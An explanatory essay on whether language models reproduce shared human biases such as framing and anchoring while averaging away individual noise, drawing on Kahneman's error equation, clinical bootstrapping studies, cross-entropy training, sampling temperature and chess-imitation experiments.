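# Do language models inherit human biases and average away human noise?

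## Bias, noise and how each is measured

Research on human judgment divides error into bias and noise. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, and averaging more judgments does not remove it. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Forecasters are biased if they all underestimate the cost of a bridge, and noisy if their estimates of it vary widely. Most groups of people are both. "Bias" in this sense means any systematic error, not only prejudice against social groups.

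The distinction between bias and noise is relevant to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them on text written by a very large number of people. A model might reproduce the errors that people share, while the errors specific to each writer cancel out. Whether this happens matters to anyone who wants to use a model's answers in place of human judgments or preferences.

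### The error equation

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy adviser Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book, compares judgment to target shooting. A team is biased if its shots cluster low and to the left of the bull's-eye, and an observer might suspect a bent gunsight. Shots scattered all around the bull's-eye mean the team is noisy, and their pattern doesn't suggest a cause.

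A single equation connects the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the judgments and the true value. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, which is the square root of their average squared difference from their own mean. The equation follows from algebra. Each error is the difference between the judgment and the group's mean plus the difference between that mean and the true value. Squaring this sum and averaging over the group eliminates the cross term, because differences from a mean always add up to zero.

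Suppose the true value is 100 and five judges answer 110, 130, 90, 120 and 150. Their mean is 120, so the bias is 20. The squared distances from 120 are 100, 100, 900, 0 and 900. They average 400, and the noise is the square root of that, which is also 20. The squared errors, measured from 100, are 100, 900, 100, 400 and 2,500. They average 800, which is the squared bias (400) plus the squared noise (400).

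If someone who always answers 120 replaced the five judges, the mean squared error would fall from 800 to 400, and all the remaining error would be bias. Averaging also reduces noise but not bias. If a hundred independent judges had the same bias and noise as these five, the noise in their average would be only 2 (20 divided by the square root of 100), but the bias would still be 20.

*When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reports a similar pattern in real people. Participants had to combine a description of a person with the proportions of lawyers and engineers in the group that the person came from. Those who did well on a test of reflective thinking consistently gave slightly too little weight to the proportions. Less reflective participants made larger errors, but these were more scattered and partly cancelled out, so their average answer was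 closer to the correct one than the reflective group's.

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the error equation is trivial but extremely important because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. He also suspected that noise is the larger problem in many situations. The equation cannot settle this, because the proportions of noise and bias differ from task to task and must be measured.

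### What each measurement needs

Noise is easier to measure than bias because researchers need only several judgments of the same case and can measure it without knowing the correct answer. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with shooting targets seen from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is hidden. A viewer can see which teams scattered their shots, but not which teams were off centre. Similarly, a researcher can measure how much doctors disagree about a patient without knowing what the patient has.

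Measuring noise also requires a reason to regard the variation as unwanted. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who reach different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. Few readers, however, would want two film critics to converge. Differences in what people value or prefer are not errors, and a standard deviation does not show whether variation comes from error or from taste.

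Bias is harder to measure than noise because it is an average error relative to a true value. Measuring it directly requires knowing that value, which for many judgments arrives late or never. The indirect method uses pairs of questions that should have the same answer. If a change that should make no difference, such as a different wording or an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand, shifts the average answer, then at least one of the two averages is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Most of the classic experiments on human bias use this indirect method.

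### Three kinds of noise

The best-known measurement of noise comes from an insurance company. Underwriters, the employees who set premiums, each put a dollar figure on realistic, routine cases in which a financial firm wanted cover against fraud, according to Kahneman's account in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* reports that 48 underwriters took part, in 2015. Kahneman calls this kind of exercise a noise audit.

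The researchers took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their two premiums by the average of the two. If one underwriter asks $9,500 and another $16,700, the difference is $7,200, the average is $13,100, and the result is 55%. The median in the audit was also 55%, while the company's executives had expected about 10%. That was also the most common answer when the researchers asked a wider group of executives (828, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*). The underwriters were trained people doing their ordinary work, yet they were far noisier than the five judges in the example above, who have a median difference of about 21%. An investment firm also found large differences when it gave one set of accounts to all its analysts. Any two valuations differed by 44% on average, as Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly.

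A figure such as 55% lumps together everything that makes two underwriters differ. *Noise* divides it into three kinds.

Level noise is variation between judges' averages, such as when some underwriters charge more than others across the board. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The cases were assigned to judges at random, so differences between the applicants can hardly explain a gap of that size.

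Pattern noise comes from judges' different reactions to particular cases. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) repeats the example in the book *Noise* of a judge who is harsher than average overall but comparatively lenient with white-collar criminals. An underwriter might likewise be generous to banks and severe with brokers. Pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise*.

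Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's answers from one occasion to the next. An underwriter who is tired, or who has just dealt with a fraudulent claim, may price a file differently than she did last month. Kahneman and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers asked software developers on two separate days how long the same task would take, and the two estimates differed by 71% on average.

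A small invented audit shows how the parts fit together. Two underwriters price the same two files, in thousands of dollars:

| | File 1 | File 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter A | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Underwriter B | 14 | 32 | 23 |
| Average | 12 | 26 | 19 |

The underwriters' averages, 15 and 23, each lie 4 from the overall average of 19, so the level noise is 4. If nothing else separated the two, A would be exactly 4 below the average on both files and would have asked 8 and 22. In fact A asked 10 and 20, which is 2 away each time, and the same holds for B. The pattern noise is therefore 2. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, who apply the scheme to cancer treatment, give the general rule:

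system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Here that is 16 + 4 = 20. In the table, the variance of the premiums is 4 on the first file and 36 on the second, which also averages 20.

If each underwriter prices each file only once, the pattern term includes occasion noise, however large the audit. The company can't tell whether A always favours the second kind of client or happened to be in a good mood that afternoon. To separate the two, it would have to give A the same file again, after enough time for A to have forgotten it.

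### Two classic tests of cognitive bias

Kahneman told Nesterak that "bias" has two meanings, an average error in a set of judgments and a psychological mechanism that pushes individuals towards a certain mistake. The second is usually called cognitive bias, and it occurs when something that should not matter has a systematic effect on judgment or choice. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky devised the two tests for it that researchers have most often given to people and, more recently, to language models.

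The first test concerns framing, the effect of describing the same options in different words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. For one group of 152, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

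| Description of the outcomes | Chose the certain programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | 22% | 78% |

The wording shifted choices by 50 percentage points. That is about ten times the standard error of the difference, so chance differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain it. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so it was not peculiar to students.

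Their explanation starts from diminishing sensitivity. Saving 600 lives feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. But 600 deaths also feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 for certain.

This problem has no correct choice, so a cautious person may reasonably take the certain programme and a bolder one the gamble. But a consistent person would make the same choice whether the outcome is described as "200 saved" or "400 dead". Because each student saw only one version, the bias can be detected only by comparing the groups, and the experiment does not identify any particular student as inconsistent.

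The second test measures anchoring, in which people's estimates are pulled toward a number they have just considered. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune land on a number between 0 and 100. They first judged whether a quantity, such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries, was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the quantity. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose starting number was 10 and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect, which counts against the idea that they weren't trying.

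To compare anchoring across questions, researchers use the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect on the median, and 1 means the median moved as far as the anchor did. Because the index uses only medians, it doesn't measure how widely people within each group disagreed.

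The result also depends on which anchors the experimenter picks. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman first asked a separate calibration group for estimates without any anchor. They then set the low and high anchors for each question at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, so that the anchors for every question were at a comparable distance from what people would have guessed without them. One of their questions, which *What have I just done?* uses as an illustration, was about the length of the Mississippi. People who first considered whether it was longer or shorter than 2,000 miles gave larger estimates than people who first considered whether it was longer or shorter than 70 miles.

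Wahid and colleagues note that a cognitive bias adds to the bias term of the error equation when people share it and to the noise term when it affects them differently. Anchoring can do either. If everyone in an office sees the number 65 before estimating, the typical estimate goes up, which adds bias. If half see 65 and the other half see 10, estimates gather around 45 in the first group and 25 in the second, which adds noise.

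Noise can also produce bias. Suppose people judge how common an event is by recalling past occasions, and misremember one occasion in ten, counting a "yes" as a "no" or the reverse. An event that happens 5% of the time will then seem to happen 14% of the time on average (90% of the true 5%, plus 10% of the other 95%). An event that happens 95% of the time will seem to happen 86% of the time. The errors are random, but the more common outcome gives people more occasions to misremember, so their estimates shift toward 50% on average, and averaging across people does not remove that shift.

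Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that many well-known biases in probability judgment arise from random error of this sort, in people who otherwise follow the rules of probability. Part of their evidence comes from combinations of judgments in which such distortions should cancel. For example, adding a person's probabilities for A and for B, then subtracting those for "A and B" and for "A or B", should give zero, and under the simple model of memory slips the result is still zero on average. In data from two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's judgments, combined in such ways, came strikingly close to what probability theory requires. If they are right, some of the error that all people share comes from random noise in each person's judgment.

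### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers adjust the function's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow in an enormous collection of human writing. The resulting base model can continue a document but has not been trained as an assistant. Developers then train it as an assistant in a stage called post-training, using examples of good answers and often ratings from people who compared several answers to the same request. When a user asks a question, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly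 the draw favours the most likely tokens.

Because of this random draw, the same question can produce different answers. Kahneman, in *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment* in Issues in Science and Technology, counted freedom from noise among the main advantages of algorithms, because an algorithm given the same problem twice will return the same answer. That is true of a fixed formula for scoring loan applications, but not necessarily of a model that samples its words. Researchers can therefore put the disease problem or the United Nations question to a model several hundred times and calculate a framing effect, an anchoring index and a standard deviation from the answers, as they would for a group of students. However, repeated answers from one model are more like one underwriter pricing the same file on many days than many underwriters each pricing it once.

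## The argument that a copy of human judgment keeps the bias and loses the noise

Decades before language models, psychologists fitted a simple equation to a clinician's judgments and found that it predicted outcomes better than the clinician did. The argument that a language model will be biased but not noisy extends this finding from one clinician to millions of writers.

### A model of one judge

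In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated the patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. A profile consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could measure each psychologist's accuracy as the correlation between their ratings and the diagnoses.

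He then built a model of each psychologist, an equation that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights only to best reproduce that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

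His explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and illness lead the same person to rate the same profile differently on different occasions, and this variation can only reduce accuracy. An equation always gives the same profile the same rating. The improvement was small, however, as the correlations for all 861 patients show:

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
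|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the panel's average ratings | 0.33 |
| The panel's average ratings | 0.35 |
| Equation with the best possible weights | 0.46 |

Making the typical psychologist consistent added 0.03, and pooling all 29 sets of weights added another 0.02. The panel's own average was slightly better than its model, probably because the psychologists shared some knowledge that a weighted sum can't represent. The gap between the weights that copy the panel (0.33) and the best possible weights (0.46) is much larger. Averaging over 29 people should have removed most of their individual quirks, so most of that gap probably comes from weighting mistakes the psychologists shared.

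Goldberg also showed algebraically when a model will beat its judge:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + nonlinear part

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, G is the correlation between that sum and the judge's own weighted sum, and Rₛ measures how closely the judge's weighted sum reproduces the judge's actual ratings. The nonlinear part is useful judgment that no weighted sum captures. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46 and Rₛ was 0.77. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by 0.77 reduces this to 0.24, and the nonlinear part adds back about 0.05, which brings the total close to the psychologist's actual 0.28. The model is more accurate because inconsistency lowered the psychologist's accuracy slightly more than the nonlinear judgment raised it.

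None of these correlations can reveal a constant error. If a psychologist rated every patient two steps too high, lowering all the ratings by two steps would not change their correlation with the diagnoses. A standard regression model fitted to a judge's ratings will always keep such an error, because its ratings of the same cases have the same average as the judge's. In this narrow setting, a copy does keep the bias and lose the noise.

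In a 1965 passage that Goldberg quotes, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser explained that fitting one set of weights to several judges removes both the judges' idiosyncrasies and the fluctuations in each judge's standards and attention. If the judges share misconceptions about which information matters, the weights will contain them too.

### How much of the judge the model needs

Researchers call replacing a judge with a model of that judge's decisions "bootstrapping". The usual explanation for its success was that the model extracts a sound underlying policy from the judge's variable behaviour. Dawes had once given this explanation himself, but in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) he saw that it needed a further test. If the judge's policy makes the model accurate, the judge's weights should do better than weights chosen at random.

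Dawes and Corrigan generated 10,000 random sets of weights for each of five prediction tasks. They fixed only the direction in which each piece of information counted, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every piece equally. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
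|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better than either in all five tasks. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which factors to consider and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. Almost any consistent rule for combining the information would have improved on the experts. The bootstrapping studies are therefore good evidence that inconsistency makes judgments less accurate, but much weaker evidence that a model captures something valuable in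 how a particular person weighs information.

On average across many studies, models of judges have predicted outcomes better than the judges themselves. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment settings in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. The average correlation with outcomes was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. The version published in 2008 covers 249 settings from 86 papers. The 0.64 was calculated with the formula above, G × Rₑ, and Karelaia and Hogarth point out that only predictions of new cases can really test a model. They also found that the models' advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise or had to work out the relevant information for themselves.

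Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, again found that models did better than the judges on average, in 35 studies that gave judges no feedback. Unlike Karelaia and Hogarth, they saw no clear evidence that expertise made a difference. The models did worse in some tasks, which can happen when the equation removes noise but also discards most of what the expert knows. When ten clinicians estimated people's IQ scores from inkblot test results, the clinicians' correlations with the real scores were at least 0.14 higher than those of their models.

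### Kahneman's extension to preferences

*Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019) records Kahneman's remarks at a September 2017 conference on the economics of AI, where he applied the clinician finding to personal choices. He said that people shown the same options twice often choose differently, and that a program could observe one person's choices and then make better ones for that person because "it will be noise free". He thought most human errors are better viewed as random noise than as bias, and he recommended replacing people with algorithms whenever possible.

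The argument is harder to test for preferences than for predictions. Goldberg could check the psychologists and their models against a diagnosis, but there is no comparable record of which holiday or job a person ought to have chosen. An experiment can therefore show that the program is more consistent than the person, but it is harder to show that its choices are better. If someone reliably takes the safe option when a question mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths, a program that copies them will do the same, so it might not serve them well even if it is free of noise.

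Dawes's result is also hard to apply to a person's preferences. Random or equal weights could replace a clinician's because they all predicted the same outcome. But if one traveller cares mostly about price and another mostly about comfort, the program has to learn each traveller's weights, and equal weights would suit neither.

In the 2022 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, Kahneman also said that algorithms learn their biases from people, but that these biases are visible in an algorithm because it lacks the noise that hides them in people. If an irrelevant number shifts estimates by 5, the shift is hard to detect among people whose estimates have a standard deviation of 20, but obvious in a program whose answers hardly vary. Kahneman added that an algorithm's bias, once found, is much easier to correct than a person's.

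These remarks concerned algorithms that give the same answer every time. In May 2023 Kahneman discussed ChatGPT with the Greek newspaper Kathimerini. Nič (2026), in *Kahneman a chatbot*, found no other interview in which he discussed language models. According to Nič, Kahneman observed that ChatGPT does not answer the same question in exactly the same way twice, but thought it was still much less noisy than human judgment.

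That comparison can mean either that ChatGPT's repeated answers differ less than one person's answers on different days, or that they differ less than the answers of different people. The second standard is much easier to meet, since different people also disagree because of their settled habits and views, and a single model may have no comparable source of variation.

### The argument for language models

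Applied to language models, the argument has four premises:

1. Human writing records a great many judgments, which contain both bias and noise.
2. Training fits a model to what those judgments have in common.
3. The errors peculiar to individual writers are independent of one another, so they cancel.
4. The errors that writers share do not cancel.

If all four premises are true, a language model should make the same systematic errors as people, but its answers should vary much less than theirs. Each premise is plausible for language models, but less certain than it was for Goldberg's equations.

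### Text is not a sample of judgments

Premise 1 is safe for Goldberg's data, which included 29 ratings of every patient. It is less safe for language models, because most of their training text does not consist of many people's answers to the same questions. Participants in the wheel-of-fortune experiment had to guess a figure that people writing about the United Nations can look up. On such questions, the written record may contain far less bias and noise than the students' guesses.

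The training text also includes textbooks on judgment, many of which print Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem with the usual answers and an explanation of why those answers are inconsistent. A model trained on such passages might answer the problem consistently because it has learned the explanation, or might reproduce the famous reversal because it has learned the usual answers. Neither result would be strong evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar decision with the same structure.

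Some very noisy judgments hardly appear in public text. The premiums that underwriters set normally stay in company files, and few people write down the estimates they make in their heads.

Premise 1 is still partly true. People publish many reviews, forecasts, verdicts and pieces of advice, and these can contain a bias that no one states openly. For example, Kahneman wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that an algorithm predicting crime from arrest records will be racially biased because arrests are. How well the premise holds depends on the topic, particularly on whether people wrote down their own judgments, facts they had looked up, or descriptions of other people's mistakes.

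### One judge and millions of writers

Premise 2 relies on an analogy between fitting a regression equation and training a language model. A regression equation removes the scatter in the judgments it is fitted to because it returns one number for each case. But a language model returns probabilities, which can preserve disagreement among writers and reproduce it when the software samples answers.

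Even if a model did converge on what its sources have in common, the result would depend on who the sources were. Suppose the premiums of the two underwriters in the earlier invented audit reflect their settled habits. A noise-free copy of underwriter A would still set premiums of $10,000 and $20,000 for the two files. A copy of the two underwriters' average would set premiums of $12,000 and $26,000, which neither underwriter has ever set.

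The copy of A removes only occasion noise. It keeps A's generally low prices and A's particular reaction to the second file. Averaging the two underwriters also removes the differences between them. An insurance company would probably welcome that, because it wants the same risk to get the same price. But if the numbers were the prices two people would pay for a pair of paintings, the average would erase a real difference in taste.

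Kahneman's 2017 proposal does not carry over directly to a chatbot, because his program would watch a single person and could keep whatever was distinctive about that person's choices. A general language model learns mostly from other people, so its answer about what someone would like may leave out that person's preferences along with the effects of their bad days.

### Independent errors and shared errors

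The errors in premise 3 cancel only if they are independent. In Issues in Science and Technology, Kahneman called independence the deep principle behind his advice on reducing noise, and said witnesses are most useful if they have not talked to each other. Writers do not work independently, because they read the same sources, quote one another and copy whole passages. If one author gets a date wrong and a thousand websites repeat it, one person's slip becomes a shared error that appears a thousand times in the training text.

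Even independent errors average out only if they are as likely to fall on one side of the truth as on the other. The random memory slips described earlier did not meet this condition.

Premise 4 is the safest of the four, since averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes. For example, Goldberg's model still fell well short of the best possible weights after he pooled the judgments of 29 psychologists. Training can remove a shared error from a language model, though. The training text may contain the correction as well as the mistake, and post-training may reward answers that avoid the mistake. Post-training may also introduce errors that the original writers never made.

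A model that shows a human-like bias has therefore not necessarily inherited it. In his 2017 remarks, Kahneman doubted that overconfidence in software comes from the same processes as overconfidence in people. Experiments can still test the argument's predictions, whatever the cause of the bias. If models keep human bias, an irrelevant number or a change of wording should shift a model's average answer in the same direction as people's and by roughly the same amount. The model's answers should also vary less than people's if models lose human noise.

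## What training and sampling do to shared and individual errors

Unlike Goldberg's equations, a language model can preserve disagreement in its probabilities. Whether the noise disappears depends on how training sets those probabilities and how the software draws an answer from them.

### Predicting a number or a distribution

Training minimises a measure of error called the loss. Regressions like Goldberg's minimise squared error. Suppose 40% of people answer a question with 50, 30% with 20 and 30% with 10. A program that may give only one number gets the lowest average squared error by answering 29, the mean. If the loss is absolute error, the distance between the prediction and each answer, the best prediction is the median, 20. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) applies the same rule to forecasters, who should report a mean if scored on squared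 error and a median if scored on absolute error.

When the program also has information about the case, minimizing squared error leads it to the conditional mean, which is the average answer for cases of that description. Bishop (1994) warned in *Mixture density networks* that this average gives very little information about the data when several answers are correct, because their average may not be correct. A robot arm might be able to reach a cup with its elbow up or down, but miss it with the elbow halfway between.

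Language models are different because their developers train them with another loss, cross-entropy. For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose 60% of writers continue a certain sentence with "yes" and 40% with "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. Its average loss is then:

loss = −0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

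The loss is 0.69 when q is 0.5, falls to a minimum of 0.67 when q matches the actual split of 0.6, and rises to 0.98 when q is 0.9. At q = 1 the loss is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to something that 40% of writers wrote.

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that this holds for any number of possible tokens, and also for whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Squared error has the same property if it measures the distance between probabilities and outcomes rather than between one answer and another. The important difference is therefore whether training requires the model to give a single answer or lets it give a probability for each possible answer.

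A perfectly trained base model, sampled at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, would answer like a writer picked at random. Trained on the five judges from the first section, it would give each of their answers a fifth of the time, so its bias, noise and mean squared error would be the same as theirs. Disagreement between people would become variation between the model's repeated answers. An insurer who tested such a model might mistake this variation for occasion noise, even though it came from stable differences between underwriters.

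Real models only approximate this ideal because their training data is limited and they must extrapolate to questions nobody has written about. The distribution they are trained to match also depends on the preceding text, so a model can answer the same question differently after text from a medical journal than after text from a forum post.

### How temperature turns a distribution into a vote

Averaging can enter when the software draws the answer. Temperature, written T, changes each probability p according to this rule:

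new probability is proportional to p^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives about 69% and 31%. Lower temperatures widen the gap further:

| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

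As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the most common answer, as if all the writers had voted. (Post-training often reduces the variety of answers too, even at temperature 1.)

A vote can give a different answer from an average, however. In the example with answers of 50, 20 and 10, a model at a temperature near zero would always answer 50, because that is the most common answer. If the true value were 28, the group's mean of 29 would have a bias of only 1. Individual answers would have a mean squared error of 310, nearly all of it noise. Lowering the temperature would remove that noise but raise the bias to 22 and the mean squared error to 484, making the model less accurate on average than a randomly chosen person.

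Temperature also works on tokens rather than on opinions. If 40% of writers answer "no", 30% "yes" and 30% "yeah", the most likely token is "no", even though 60% of the writers mean yes.

### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose nine independent judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 73% of the time. With 25 such judges, this rises to about 85%. But if each judge has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of nine will be right about 27% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 15%.

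Voting discards the minority's answer, which is wrong on some questions and right on others. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the majority of the nine judges would score 50%, the same as one judge alone, but its mistakes would be more concentrated on the questions that people tend to get wrong.

The same thing can happen to a cognitive bias. Suppose a model exactly reproduced the choices of Tversky and Kahneman's students in the disease problem. At temperature 1 it would choose the certain programme 72% of the time when the question was worded in terms of lives saved and 22% of the time when it was worded in terms of lives lost, a framing effect of 50 percentage points. At temperature 0.5 the figures would be about 87% and 7%, or 80 points apart. Near zero the model would always choose the certain programme in the lives-saved version and always gamble in the lives-lost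 version, so its answers to each version would be less noisy but the framing effect would have doubled to 100 points.

Anchoring is less predictable because the answers lie on a scale. At low temperature, the effect depends on the most common estimate in each group, and the gap between those two estimates can be larger or smaller than the gap between the medians.

### Chess models that outplay the people they copy

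Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model that only imitates people can outperform all of them. Their analysis assumes that several experts contribute equally to the training data on every question and that the model fits the data perfectly, so its probabilities are the average of the experts'. At temperature 1, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's. At a low enough temperature, the model beats the best expert if and only if always giving the most common answer would.

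A model trained on just one expert can outperform that expert if the expert knows the right answer but sometimes chooses at random. Goldberg gave a similar explanation for why a model of a psychologist could outperform the psychologist.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill clearly. They trained small networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The records included moves and results but not player ratings, and the models were not given the rules or shown the board. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine.

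At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The models outplayed the strongest players in their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

*Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), a shorter account of the work, compares the low-temperature model to a beginner in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players. Everyone shouts a move, and the beginner plays the loudest suggestion. Each audience member blunders now and then, but most rarely make the same blunder at the same time, so the beginner plays better than any of them.

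An analysis of 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players supports this account. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this pattern if the vote mattered mainly where an individual player might make a serious mistake.

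The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. In this report's terms, they suggest that more of the stronger players' remaining errors are shared. As evidence, they found that the stronger groups' moves varied less in positions that had occurred more than 100 times. This comparison leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. Alternatively, about 1500 may have been the limit for such a small network playing without a board, since all three models ended up near that level.

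*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested Allie, a larger model trained on 91 million games, against people on Lichess. When Allie imitated players of its opponents' strength and sampled at temperature 1, it performed at a rating of 1134 against opponents rated about 1100. This fits the prediction that a model sampled at temperature 1 plays roughly as well as the people it imitates. When Allie imitated 2500-rated players and always chose the most likely move, it reached 1799 against the same group. The target rating and the sampling method changed together, so we can't credit the improvement to temperature alone.

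Against opponents rated about 2500, the two versions reached ratings of only 2136 and 2260. A version that also searched possible future moves reached 2528. Choosing the most popular move does not replace calculating several moves ahead, as strong players do.

*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding as established but does not test it. The paper's model imitates players rated at least 1800 and always plays its most likely legal move. It reached a rating of 1837, but on a scale set by a chess engine, so this rating is not comparable with the players' Lichess ratings.

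Outside chess, Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers on a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages. They do not regard any of these results as evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not. Lowering the temperature removes scattered mistakes from what the experts already do.

### Mistakes that many writers share

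In the main follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues studied facts instead of chess moves. They built a large network of facts about invented people and places, so that no model could have encountered them before. They then simulated experts who were each right about some of the facts and wrong about the rest, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs that expressed the experts' beliefs.

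With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to that of the individual experts.

The correct answer could win even though most experts were wrong, because they were wrong in different ways. About 20 of the 100 would choose it, while the other 80 would split their votes among many false answers. If those 80 had all copied the same mistake, it would have won by 80 votes to 20.

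Abreu and colleagues recognise that people without expertise often share misconceptions, so a vote is not always reliable. But a model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a cryptographer is right 90% of the time about cryptography and 30% of the time about law, and a lawyer has the reverse record. Across both subjects, each is right 60% of the time. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that copies them at temperature 1 will be right 60% of the time. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, the model will be right 84% of the time (90% of 90%, plus 10% of 30%).

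In this example the model surpasses both experts without a low temperature. This is consistent with the earlier proof because the proof assumed that every expert contributes equally on every question. Abreu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model became more accurate as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects, and its accuracy was nearly perfect with enough experts. However, the simulation generated each expert's false beliefs separately, so it tested the value of specialisation more directly than it tested resistance to a widely shared myth.

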